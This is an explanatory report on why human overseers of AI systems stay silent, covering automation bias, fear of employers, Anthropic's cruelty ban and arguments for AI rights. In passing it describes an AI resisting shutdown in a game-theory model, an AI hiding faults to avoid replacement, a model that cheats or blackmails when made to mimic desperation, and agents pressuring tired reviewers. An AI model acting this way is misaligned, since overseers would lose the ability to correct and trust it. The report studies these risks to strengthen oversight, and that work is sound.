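People might be more careful with an AI system that works with them for months. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 employees from 11 teams at a large technology company in June and July 2026. The teams had added an AI agent to their group chats and shared documents, where it filed bug reports, scheduled meetings and sometimes commented on how colleagues spoke to each other. The interviewees were not its appointed overseers, but they could correct or ignore it, and their teams could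 remove it.

Many of them did not treat the agent as an authority. One called it a "failing apprentice" and another a "talkative intern". One engineering lead told it to "stop talking" in front of the whole team. Some employees resented being directed by it, and one interviewee described feeling "babysat". Another noticed that colleagues who would patiently explain something to a junior employee were less forgiving when the agent needed help.

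Other interviewees had become more guarded. One moved some conversations to a chat without the agent. The agent sometimes sent people private messages about their tone, and another interviewee felt a need to be "super positive all the time" because it would otherwise complain. This is a kind of pre-emption, since the employee changed what to say in anticipation of an AI's reaction, but it concerned ordinary talk among colleagues rather than objections to the agent's work. Seventeen interviews are too few to tell how common either attitude was.

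The interviews also included a case of people staying silent for a reason other than fear or courtesy. One employee said that when the agent responded to a request for help in the chat, colleagues no longer replied because they assumed someone was dealing with it. The agent was not helping. An overseer could make the same mistake by assuming that an automated check had already covered a risk.

One interviewee wondered whether human manners should apply to much more capable systems, and asked whether it would be acceptable for agents to interrupt if they were "mega powerful gods" with the right answer every time. The hypothetical suggests that people could stop contradicting AI without being afraid of it, because someone who believes a system is always right has no reason to object to what it does.

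### Automation bias

When automation bias leads people to accept a machine's output without doubting it, they can make *omission errors* or *commission errors*. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated omission errors in a 1999 experiment with students who monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually reliable. When the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges plainly showed, 59% of the students with the aid responded correctly, compared with 97% of those who had only the gauges. The students with the aid had apparently stopped checking the gauges for themselves.

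Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had found commission errors among professional pilots a year earlier. In a flight simulator, a warning message falsely reported an engine fire while the other instruments showed that the engine was normal. Every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down. About two-thirds later remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire, though the simulator had shown none. The pilots who remembered this evidence probably weren't hiding doubts about the warning.

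Language models may make this problem worse. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) summarises research suggesting that fluent answers can hide how a model reached them and the limits of its competence. Explanations don't reliably help, because they can make people more willing to accept advice, whether or not it is correct. Requiring people to think about a problem before they see the AI's answer does reduce overreliance, which supports the sceptics' diagnosis. Thinking first gives people a chance to form doubts, but it doesn't make it safer to express them.

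### Doctors who received wrong advice

In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received correct advice on every case. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases.

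Doctors who received only correct advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 21. Training in the critical use of AI evidently hadn't fully protected the doctors against wrong advice.

The trial doesn't show that the doctors would have done better without AI, because it had no group working alone. Correct advice probably raised the first group's scores, so some of the difference reflects help that the second group didn't get. The researchers also didn't record whether doctors who gave wrong answers had first suspected that the advice was wrong.

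Experience seems to offer some protection against trusting AI too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the right category for about 80% of the images when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. This study also lacked a comparison with unaided work.

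### How automation bias differs from deference

In the database example, the deferential reviewer still had a doubt after the agent assured her about the copied records, but she approved the plan anyway. A reviewer with automation bias would have taken the same assurance to mean that the copy worked, and approved the plan without doubt.

Automation bias makes reviewers less likely to detect problems, while deference makes them less likely to voice the problems they detect. Guaranteeing that nobody will punish a reviewer for refusing could help only if she is privately worried. Otherwise, she needs a reason to look again, such as a test of the copy that she must run before approving.

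The two are difficult to separate in most experiments. Qazi's doctors had no colleague to embarrass and no boss to annoy, so social pressure is an unlikely explanation for their mistakes. But some may have preferred a different diagnosis and deferred to ChatGPT because they thought it knew more medicine. Asking for a confidential estimate of the advice's reliability before each final answer would have helped to distinguish the two.

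Both failures can also occur in the same situation. In the 1966 hospital experiment, about half of the nurses who complied said they had noticed the overdose, so the sceptics' explanation fits only the other half.

### Why better systems are harder to check

Trusting a machine is often sensible. As an AI system improves, an overseer who disagrees with it is more likely to be the one who is wrong.

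For example, suppose a reviewer doubts 80% of faulty plans and, mistakenly, about 5% of sound ones. If one plan in five is faulty, her doubts are right 80% of the time. If a better agent produces only one faulty plan in a hundred, they are right about 14% of the time. Her judgement is the same, but with so many more sound plans, most of her doubts are false alarms, and she may reasonably start to ignore them.

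Ignoring them could still be a serious mistake. A 14% chance that a plan will destroy the company's customer records is a good reason to stop and test the copy. How much she should trust the agent depends on how often it is right, how much damage a fault would do, and how easily she can check.

When faults are rare, she also has little chance to find out how good she is at spotting them. If one plan in a thousand is faulty and she reviews 50 a day, she meets a fault about once a month. If she misses it and nothing breaks at once, she may count it as another success. The faults that remain may be subtler, since developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. Choudhuri and colleagues mention studies that link routine, trusting use of AI with a decline in experts' unaided judgement, which would make checking even harder.

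Shao and colleagues expect the danger of overtrust to grow as systems become more fluent and confident, even if they also become more accurate. The arithmetic gives some support to this forecast. The danger would exist even if overseers felt completely free to object.

### From blunt users to candid overseers

The sceptics' claim about trust is better supported than their claim about candour, because the studies of bluntness mostly measured how people word requests, not whether they raise objections. Most messages to a chatbot are requests, and leaving out "please" takes no courage. Pointing out that something is wrong can take courage, because it may delay a project or embarrass a colleague. Research on employee silence also found that how often people speak up is a poor guide to how much they withhold.

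The users were also in a much easier position than many overseers. They could close the window, start again or switch to another product, and usually nobody else saw what they had typed. A developer who rejects an agent's code may have to defend that decision to the colleague who set up the agent. She might tell the agent bluntly that its code is bad, then mention only "a few small concerns" in her report to her manager.

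Bluntness may also depend on who is in charge. Chatbot users speak like the airline captains, who chose commands where first officers chose hints, as one would expect of people who give the orders and have little to lose. The users' tone is good evidence that most people are not afraid of chatbots now. But the argument from fear is about systems that could affect people's careers, and the way people speak to chatbots doesn't show how they would speak to such a system.

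The evidence counts against a simple version of the courtesy argument, that people are too polite to tell a machine it is wrong. Users complain when a chatbot ignores them, and challenging its reasoning usually helps. But an overseer who is comfortable contradicting an AI agent can still approve its work because she doesn't want to contradict her manager.

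## The view that overseers fear their employers, not the AI

Someone usually has a stake in an AI system at work, such as the manager who ordered it, the client who paid for it, or the team racing to release it before a competitor does. An overseer who objects to the system may therefore seem to be objecting to them, and they can damage her career. On this view, she could tell an AI agent bluntly that its plan is dangerous and still say nothing in a meeting with the manager who bought the agent.

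Research on employee silence makes this view plausible because it finds that many employees believe people take offence at criticism of something they helped to create. The evidence about AI comes from surveys of office staff, from Polish employment advisers and American nurses who worked under an algorithm's recommendations, and from people who build AI.

### Surveys of employees who use AI

WRITER (2026), a company that sells AI agents to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 2,400 people between December 2025 and January 2026, half of them senior executives and half other employees. According to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*, 28% of the employees had seen an AI tool produce dangerously wrong, unethical or biased output at work. Three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour internally because they feared retaliation.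 Yet 90% of the executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI.

The executives may have been less wrong than this suggests. Even if three in ten employees feel unsafe, most may feel comfortable, and an executive could have been thinking of the typical employee. But executives who assume everyone feels free to speak have little reason to ask why nobody complains.

The figures can't provide a voicing rate either, because they don't show how many of the 28% reported what they saw, and some of those who felt unsafe may never have seen a fault. Few respondents were professional overseers. WRITER's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) describes the employees as non-technical staff who used AI, and WRITER's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) shows that half of them were managers.

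Employees had some reason to be careful. In the same survey, 60% of executives said they planned to lay off people who can't or won't use AI, although Angelo (2026), in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*, says they were only considering it. Seventy-seven percent said that employees who refused to become proficient wouldn't be considered for promotion. Reporting a fault is different from refusing to use a tool, but an employee might worry that her manager won't see the difference. Junior staff may feel this most. *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), from SHRM, an American association of human resources professionals, found that 45% of entry-level and early-career workers felt pressure to use AI.

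WRITER also sells companies the means to supervise AI agents, so it gains from showing that companies supervise AI badly. Organise, which published *Worker power in the AI era* (2025), is a campaigning platform for workers and has different interests. Of the 2,000 members who answered, 51.5% reported having no say in decisions about AI at work and finding out about them afterwards. Some feared repercussions if they questioned the introduction of AI, but Organise doesn't give a percentage.

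Surveys about reporting problems of any kind are a useful comparison. *Trust @Work* (2026) is by Outten & Golden, an American law firm that represents whistleblowers. *Protected disclosure survey report* (2026) is by Ombudsman New Zealand, the official who advises people on reporting wrongdoing.

| Survey | Who answered | What they might report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRITER | 1,200 employees who use AI | Harmful or unethical AI behaviour | About 30% felt unsafe |
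| Outten & Golden | More than 1,000 Americans | Any issue at work | Fear of consequences would stop 33% |
| Ombudsman New Zealand | 654 people in paid work | Serious wrongdoing | 23% thought their job would not be safe, and 32% were unsure |

People seem roughly as afraid to report a faulty AI system as to report anything else, though the questions differed too much for an exact comparison. This fits the view that they fear their employer. If the AI itself frightened them, the figure for AI systems should be noticeably higher. However, the employees in WRITER's survey were using tools with little power over them, so the comparison can't show how people would react to a system that had such power.

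The New Zealand survey also suggests the fear has some basis. Of 87 people who had made a formal disclosure, 56% said it had caused them problems, and about one in six said they had lost their job.

### What it costs to override a machine

An overseer who is allowed to reject a system's output may still find it burdensome to do so. Some organisations require her to justify each override in writing and others require a supervisor's approval, while accepting the output usually requires neither. *Between the Algorithm’s Recommendation and the Individual’s Will*, a law article, points out that rules about who must justify a decision can make rejecting the system's output "institutionally costly".

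Blame adds to the cost, because the consequences for the overseer depend on what she did as well as on whether she was right:

| | The system was right | The system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She followed it** | Nothing happens | She can say that she followed procedure |
| **She overrode it** | The mistake is hers alone | She prevented a harm that nobody saw |

Suppose she expects four times as much blame for wrongly overriding the system as for wrongly following it. If she cared only about blame, she should override it only when she is more than 80% sure that it is wrong. But if an undetected fault would cost her employer 50 times as much as an unnecessary check, the employer should want her to object whenever the chance of a fault is above about 2%. When the chance is between 2% and 80%, she protects herself by keeping quiet about a risk that her employer would want to know about.

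The numbers are invented, but they show why a careful person might approve something she doubts. In the previous section's example, a reviewer's doubts about a very reliable agent were right about 14% of the time. That is well within the range where the company needs to hear her doubts but she has a reason to keep them to herself.

Fear doesn't explain every case of an overseer staying silent. An overseer with 40 cases waiting may not object because she has no time to write the required justification, even if her manager would welcome the objection. Fear can also push her to object if she could be punished for approving a fault, as fear of malpractice suits may have done for nurses. But that punishment is uncertain and may come years later, while she would have to write the justification that day.

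### Polish job centres from 2014 to 2019

The earlier example of Poland's algorithm for profiling unemployed people, where local managers discouraged overrides, illustrates these burdens. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), a job centre employee interviewed each jobseeker at a computer, and the system scored every answer from 0 to 8. The total determined which of three profiles the person was given, and people in the third could apply for very little help. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reported that a third of Poland's unemployed were in that group and that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category.

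Many staff did not trust the system. According to an official evaluation that GISWatch cites, 44% said it was useless in their everyday work. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) concluded from interviews, documents and statistics that staff were still reluctant to override it because of policy and organisational factors, including electronic surveillance, management and working conditions. Automation bias can't be the whole explanation, because these employees doubted the algorithm and still let its results stand. GISWatch does report that many others treated the computer as the ultimate decision-maker, so automation bias and organisational pressure probably both affected decisions in the same offices.

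Staff also found ways to avoid the algorithm's result without openly correcting it. GISWatch reports that they sometimes adjusted a profile to suit what the jobseeker wanted. An adviser could, for instance, choose different answers during the interview so that the computer produced the category the adviser preferred. This would help the jobseeker, but the adviser would appear in the records to have agreed with the algorithm. The ministry would not learn about the fault, and the next jobseeker would face the same scoring.

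The objections that ended the system came from outside the job centres. Unlike the advisers, the campaigners at the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights organisation, didn't work for the managers whose system they were criticising. They persuaded Poland's Human Rights Commissioner to take the matter to the Constitutional Court. In 2018 the court ruled against the law behind the profiling, on procedural grounds, and the government abandoned the system the following year.

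Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) returned to the case in *How Context Matters* and identified four influences on oversight by frontline staff: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The paper argues that earlier research concentrated on why people rely too much on machines and neglected the circumstances in which they work. The algorithm was a simple scoring system that couldn't respond to the advisers, so fear of it is very unlikely to explain their silence.

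### Nurses and sepsis alerts

American nurses have described similar rules in hospitals that use software to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises a June 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report about Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in Sacramento, California. The software flagged a patient as having sepsis, but Beebe was sure the alert was wrong because it hadn't taken the patient's leukaemia into account. Hospital rules required nurses to follow a set protocol after an alert unless a doctor approved an override.

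Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, published in March 2025, describes a case involving Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada. The hospital's computer flagged a new patient for sepsis, and the protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. Hart found that the patient was on dialysis and that her kidneys might not cope with the fluid. Scientific American reports that the charge nurse, who was supervising the shift, told him to give it anyway because of the alert. He refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered a different treatment.

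The software started the dispute, but the pressure on Hart came from his supervisor, who was applying a hospital rule. Hart resisted, unlike most of the nurses in the 1966 experiment on unsafe telephone orders. His case doesn't show that most nurses would resist now, because those who gave in to an alert they doubted have less reason to tell a reporter about it. Hart might also have found it harder to resist if no doctor had been within earshot.

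American Nurse reports a survey of 2,300 nurses by the largest nurses' union in the US. Among those in workplaces where AI heavily directs care, 69% said the algorithm routinely contradicted what they knew to be right, and most said they couldn't override it. The union campaigns on its members' working conditions, so its figures need the same caution as WRITER's. Being unable to override an alert also differs from self-censorship, because the nurse hasn't chosen to hold back. She can still report that the alert is wrong, but she may stop if her reports change nothing for the patient she is treating.

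### How oversight can protect a faulty system

If overseers rarely override a system, its owners can point to the overseers as proof that it is safe. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that these policies have two flaws, the second of which follows from the first:

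1. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong.
2. The policies nevertheless make it acceptable for governments to use faulty or controversial algorithms, because a human is supposedly there to catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can shift the blame to the employee who approved the result.

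Green's first point mostly supports those who think overseers trust machines too much. His second point doesn't depend on why oversight fails. Polish officials could have cited a low number of overrides as a sign that the profiling worked, whether advisers had missed its mistakes or noticed them and kept quiet.

His argument also suggests that following the machine may not be safe. An employee may be blamed both for overriding a system that was right and for approving one that was wrong. Quiet workarounds like those in Poland then become more attractive, because she has little protection either way.

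Green proposes that the agency justify the system before anyone has to oversee it. The agency would explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. It could not adopt the system until the public had reviewed and approved the explanation. This would move the burden of justification from the employee who doubts a result to the organisation that wants to use the system. Employees would still need to object to individual results, because a public review can't anticipate every case, such as that of a patient on dialysis.

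He was writing about tools such as those that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, before governments and companies began using AI agents. The incentive he describes is at least as strong now. A company that runs thousands of agents can reassure customers that a person approves every important action, even if that person has never refused one.

### Staff at AI companies in 2026

People who build AI have their own reason to fear their employers, because part of their pay is often in shares whose value may depend on the next release. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency. In the survey, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42%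 mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

Both fears are about people and money, which fits the view that employers are the problem. But the survey is weak evidence for how often silence weakens oversight. It combined safety concerns with doubts about a product's accuracy or abilities, and "AI workers" is a broader group than the people who check systems. The result is also close to the 85% of MBA students who recalled keeping quiet with a boss, which most people in any industry can remember doing.

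*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives reasons employees might also withhold information from outside reviewers who check whether a company follows its own safety rules. They may worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or about creating evidence that the company knew of a danger and did nothing. The paper also cites research in which groups behaved more dishonestly when their members shared a reward. At an AI company, the shared reward might be a release that everyone has worked towards or a rise in the company's value.

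Organisations sometimes act on bad news about a system. The UK AI Security Institute stopped its hacking exercise soon after the first alert and published criticism of its own test design. But the institute had no product to sell, so this is weak evidence of how companies with money at stake would act.

A company could make bad news easier to deliver by setting a formal test in advance. Suppose its rules forbid the release of any model that deceives users in more than 1% of test conversations, and a new model does so in 3%. A tester who reports that result is doing what her job requires, and she doesn't have to decide on her own whether her unease justifies delaying a launch. The people who still want to release the model then have to explain why.

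Even if the company then shelved the model, outsiders would learn little about how freely individual employees spoke. One of them might have noticed a problem that no test covered and said nothing. Employees also choose what to test, how strictly to score it and how to describe a borderline result, and they can be lenient in any of these choices.

### Telling the two fears apart

Fear of an employer and fear of the AI can produce the same silence, so separating them requires changing one possible cause while keeping the other constant. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) varied only the human audience. Workers gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then switch to it. They switched in about 30.5% of cases in the ordinary condition and 26.2% when an evaluator could see whether they had relied on the AI. The AI was the same in both conditions, so the human audience must have caused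 the difference.

These workers followed the AI less when somebody was watching, which suggests that fear of an employer doesn't always make people submit to a machine. They apparently didn't want to look dependent on the AI. Their accuracy didn't improve, so they hadn't simply become more selective. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) found a similar worry among employees who hid their experience of AI from colleagues who might judge them for it.

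The employer view is consistent with this if people do whatever they think the evaluator wants. In a company that plans to dismiss people who won't use AI, the same concern for appearances should make employees follow the AI more. Researchers could test the employer view by telling half of the participants that their manager is enthusiastic about a system and the other half that she is sceptical of it. If fear of the AI were the main cause, the manager's opinion should make little difference.

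A fuller experiment would measure the share of noticed faults that overseers report. It would independently vary whether the manager sees who objected, and whether the agent sees it and will work with that person again. If overseers fear their employer, they should report more when the manager can't identify them. If they fear the AI, they should report more when their names are hidden from the agent, even if the manager knows who objected.

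Fear of the employer and fear of the AI may be hard to tell apart outside a laboratory. If an agent logs every refusal and sends the manager a weekly summary, an overseer who hides her doubts from the agent may be doing so because she fears the manager.

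## The view that considerate treatment and some concession can serve oversight

Some AI developers and scholars think people can treat AI systems decently and still check them strictly. They disagree that a company should have its overseers show AI systems no consideration, even if courtesy and fear can weaken objections. A few argue that giving AI systems something of real value would make them less dangerous.

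The evidence for this view comes from one company's rules, tests of how AI models respond to rude and polite prompts, and mathematical models of conflict. Nobody seems to have measured how overseers behave when AI systems receive considerate treatment and some concessions.

### Courtesy of manner and concession of substance

The reviewer in the database example could write, "Thanks for the careful work on the copying script. I'm refusing this plan because nobody has tested the copy, and the last step destroys the only fallback." Her message is polite but still a full objection. A rude approval, such as "fine, whatever, just run it", would let the agent delete the records.

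Politeness becomes softening when it changes what a reader learns about the fault. A reviewer can thank the agent for its script without hiding anything, but writing "might be worth a quick check" about a serious danger makes it sound minor. She could test her wording by asking whether a colleague who read only her comment would know that the plan must not run.

A *concession of substance* gives the AI system something the overseer would otherwise have withheld, such as a permission or a lighter check. It counts as appeasement only if the aim is to avoid a hostile reaction. A company might instead make a concession because it thinks it owes the system one, or because it expects something in return.

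### Anthropic's rules on the treatment of its models

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced new rules for its users, which took effect on 12 November, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). The *Usage Policy* now forbids users to "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models".

CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes Anthropic as saying the ban covers only extreme cases, in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in fiction, and testing and research are still allowed. An overseer who tells Claude ten times that its code is dangerous has an obvious purpose, so the ban shouldn't affect her.

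Anthropic enforces the ban mainly through a feature it introduced in August 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that the two models could end a chat when the user asked them to, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect an abusive user had failed. Anthropic told them not to end a chat if someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed what the company called apparent distress when users persistently sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations when it could.

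Letting a model end a chat is a real but small concession. The user can't continue that conversation, but can start a new one at once or edit an earlier message and carry on from there. The model also stops working in a chat it ends, so the feature doesn't let it proceed with a plan that someone has rejected.

The ban doesn't seem intended to make oversight gentler. The same policy requires a qualified person to review high-risk recommendations, such as medical or legal advice, and to have the authority to change them. When Claude controls physical equipment that could cause serious harm, a person must be able to stop the equipment at any time.

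### Three reasons for courtesy

Anthropic's main reason for the 2025 feature was that its models might have welfare, meaning that things could go well or badly for them. The company was highly uncertain about this but thought the possibility justified precautions that were easy to take. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the researcher Kyle Fish put the chance that Claude was conscious at 15% in 2025, while Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has publicly rejected the idea that AI could be conscious.

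If an employer tells overseers that a model might suffer, they could become more reluctant to stop it. When the robot Nao begged people not to switch it off, some left it on because they felt sorry for it. But the employer could also tell overseers that stopping a model is always acceptable and that they need only avoid gratuitous cruelty. It would be useful to test whether that instruction works.

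A second reason concerns the user's own character. Rosie Campbell of Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies the possible welfare of AI, told CNN that cruelty towards objects is probably corrosive even if the objects don't matter for their own sake. She drew a comparison with parents who ask their children to say "please" and "thank you" to Amazon's Alexa (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic says you can't be mean to Claude. It's not about feelings*). This reason to avoid cruelty doesn't require anyone to hide a fault. A parent can insist on manners and still let the child tell Alexa that its answer was wrong.

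The third reason is that courteous users get better answers, but the evidence is mixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* summarises two studies. In 2024 Ziqi Yin and colleagues tested prompts in English, Chinese and Japanese, and found that rude wording often made answers worse but extra courtesy didn't reliably improve them. In 2025 Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar gave ChatGPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in different tones, and it answered 84.8% correctly on average with the rudest prompts and 80.8% with the most polite.

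The difference amounts to two questions on a 50-question test. Dobariya and Kumar ran the test ten times, which evens out random variation between runs but can't show whether another 50 questions would give the same result. Both studies also used older models. Jindong Wang, an AI researcher at William & Mary who has studied the effect of emotional wording, told CNN that the latest models are less sensitive to it.

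Gold reports that when Anthropic caused Claude Sonnet 4.5 to mimic desperation, the model became more likely to cheat or blackmail, while a calm state made both less likely. This is weaker support for courtesy than it may seem, because it doesn't show that rude users make a model desperate or that polite users calm it.

The prospect of better answers is therefore a weak reason for an overseer to be polite. She has a stronger reason if insults would take the place of explaining what is wrong. Users in Searchable's analysis had more success with calm corrections than with swearing, though perhaps for other reasons.

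### Whether the ban discourages harsh testing

To find out whether a model will break its rules under pressure, a red-teamer may have to insult it for an hour, threaten to delete it or invent a cruel scenario. From the transcript alone, her work could look much like the behaviour Anthropic forbids. If she expected to lose her account, she might pre-emptively choose a gentler test, without anyone having punished her, and miss a fault that appears only under sustained abuse.

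Anthropic's explanation answers this worry fairly well, because its stated exceptions include testing and research, and a test has a purpose. But those exceptions appear in the announcement, while the line in the policy itself mentions only "sustained and needless" conduct. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) notes that the company has set no precise threshold. The policy also lets Anthropic suspend or end a user's access for any violation, so a cautious tester without a contract or a lawyer might still hold back.

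Another rule in the policy probably restricts independent testers more. Users may not deliberately bypass a model's safeguards without Anthropic's prior authorisation. This includes *jailbreaking*, which means wording a request so that the model produces harmful output it should refuse. A red-teamer who tricks Claude into giving dangerous instructions could break this rule without being cruel. Authorisation protects testers who have it, but it also lets Anthropic decide who may test its own model's safeguards.

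Goa found no published figures on how often Claude ends conversations. Such figures, along with a count of how many of those conversations were tests, would help show whether the exceptions work.

### The case for AI rights as a safety measure

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose concessions that go far beyond politeness. They argue that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They have in mind future systems, conscious or not, that match or outperform people at most valuable work, pursue long-term plans and have some goals that people don't share.

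Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. If the system's goals turn out to overlap only 40% with the developer's, the developer has a strong reason to shut it down and build one whose goals overlap 80%. The system can predict this, and a shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. Its resistance gives people a stronger reason to attack it.

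Salib and Goldstein describe this as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. The payoffs in this table are invented to show the structure. The first number in each cell is the value to humans and the second is the value to the AI:

| | The AI holds back | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
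| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI holds back, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The AI has the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

Threatening to punish the AI would add little, because it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein also don't think that rights protecting its wellbeing, such as a right against arbitrary shutdown, would be enough. People couldn't credibly promise to respect such rights as AI systems became more capable. The rights are also roughly *zero-sum*, meaning that one side gains only what the other gives up, so in many cases they would be too small to change either side's best choice. An earlier abstract of *AI Rights for Human Safety* gives a right not to suffer needless harm, like those that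 some animals have, as an example of a right that would have little effect. Anthropic's ban on cruelty gives similar protection, so by this reasoning it may be decent but shouldn't do much for safety.

Contracts are different because both sides gain. For example, people could give an AI computing power for its own projects in return for a cancer treatment. Courts could enforce many small exchanges, though a contract not to destroy each other would be worthless because nobody would be left to enforce it. The value of these exchanges would grow over time, and either side would lose all of it by attacking. If future trade raised each side's payoff from peace from 3 to 8, both would do better by holding back than by launching a surprise attack, which has a payoff of 4.

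With these numbers, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first. Trade makes peace stable once each side expects peace, but it doesn't create that expectation. Trade also works only while people have something an AI wants. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to offer even after AI surpasses them at everything, because an AI might gain by leaving some tasks to people and spending its own time on more valuable ones.

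This argument concerns war between humans and AI, and its implications for everyday oversight are less clear. An AI that expects to lose everything when someone finds a fault has a reason to hide the fault. If it could keep some property after being shut down or replaced, it might have less to gain from hiding it. But the right to sue could give overseers a new reason to keep quiet, because a stop order could lead to a lawsuit and an AI with money could hire good lawyers.

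A law could reduce that problem by making the employer liable instead of the reviewer, or by exempting safety decisions. Salib and Goldstein see the rights as a foundation for imposing legal duties on AI systems, which makes sense because a fine can deter only a system that has something to lose. They don't claim that the rights would be enough on their own.

### When giving way invites more demands

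The usual argument against appeasement is that it encourages the next challenger. Daniel Treisman, a political scientist, examined this argument in *Rational Appeasement* (Treisman, 2004). He defined appeasement as making one-sided concessions to an actual or potential challenger in the hope of avoiding or delaying conflict.

His basic model has a central state that demands a payment from two provinces in turn. Each province can pay or refuse, and the state can respond to a refusal by fighting or giving way. If the state fights, it collects the payment only if it is strong, but fighting harms both sides either way. The provinces don't know whether the state is strong.

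Suppose the payment is 3 and a fight costs each side 2. The second province loses 3 if it pays. If it refuses, a strong state fights and the province loses 5, while a weak state gives way because it has no later challenger to impress, and the province loses nothing. The province should pay if it thinks the state is at least 60% likely to be strong. In general, the threshold is *t*/(*t* + *k*), where *t* is the payment and *k* is the cost of a fight.

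Now suppose the provinces put that chance at 70% and the first one refuses. If a weak state gives way, it reveals its weakness, and the second province refuses too. If it fights as a strong state would, it loses 2, but the second province still thinks the chance is 70% and pays 3. The weak state gains 1 overall by bluffing, so it should fight.

Treisman added the assumption that resources are limited. In a simplified version of his argument, even a strong state has the resources for only one fight. If it fights the first province, it collects 3 but uses up 2 in the fight. The second province sees that the state is exhausted and refuses to pay, so the state ends up with 1. If the state lets the first province go, it can still threaten the second, which pays 3. Giving way also doesn't damage the state's reputation, because strong and weak states would both do it.

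In Treisman's full model, appeasement is the better strategy when fighting would bring heavy losses, or when the stakes are either high or low. He thinks selective concessions slowed the British Empire's decline, while Philip IV's Spain hastened its own decline by fighting to protect its reputation. But appeasement is never rational when the challenger means to destroy its opponent in a single round. It can make sense against a challenger with unlimited long-run aims if each demand is limited, because the delay may help the state survive longer.

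### An overseer facing many copies of one model

Treisman doesn't discuss AI, so the application of his model to overseers is this report's own. Suppose a reviewer supervises 50 copies of the same agent and needs half an hour to contest a plan. She can contest at most 16 plans in an eight-hour day. If she spends the morning arguing about variable names, she may not have time to contest another copy's plan to delete a database. It is sensible for her to let minor issues go, just as a state with limited troops shouldn't fight over every province.

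The comparison supports fewer concessions than it first seems to, because oversight differs from Treisman's model in several ways.

Refusing an AI agent's plan can be much easier than fighting a war. A reviewer can reject it in seconds unless the agent argues at length or her employer demands a written justification. Her employer can remove most of her reason to give way by making refusals quick.

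The copies are also unlikely to differ from one another as provinces do. If one copy presses for a permission in a given situation, the other 49 will probably press for it too, so she can't count on facing fewer demands from them. What they learn from her response depends on how the company runs them. Copies that share a memory could all learn that persistence works on her, but copies with no memory and no access to records couldn't, and being firm with one of them wouldn't deter the rest. Training could still teach later versions that persistence works if it rewarded successful pressure.

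Some concessions, such as letting an agent delete the only backup or approve its own future actions, would leave the overseer unable to object again. These resemble the case in which the challenger can win everything in one round, and she should refuse them however tired she is.

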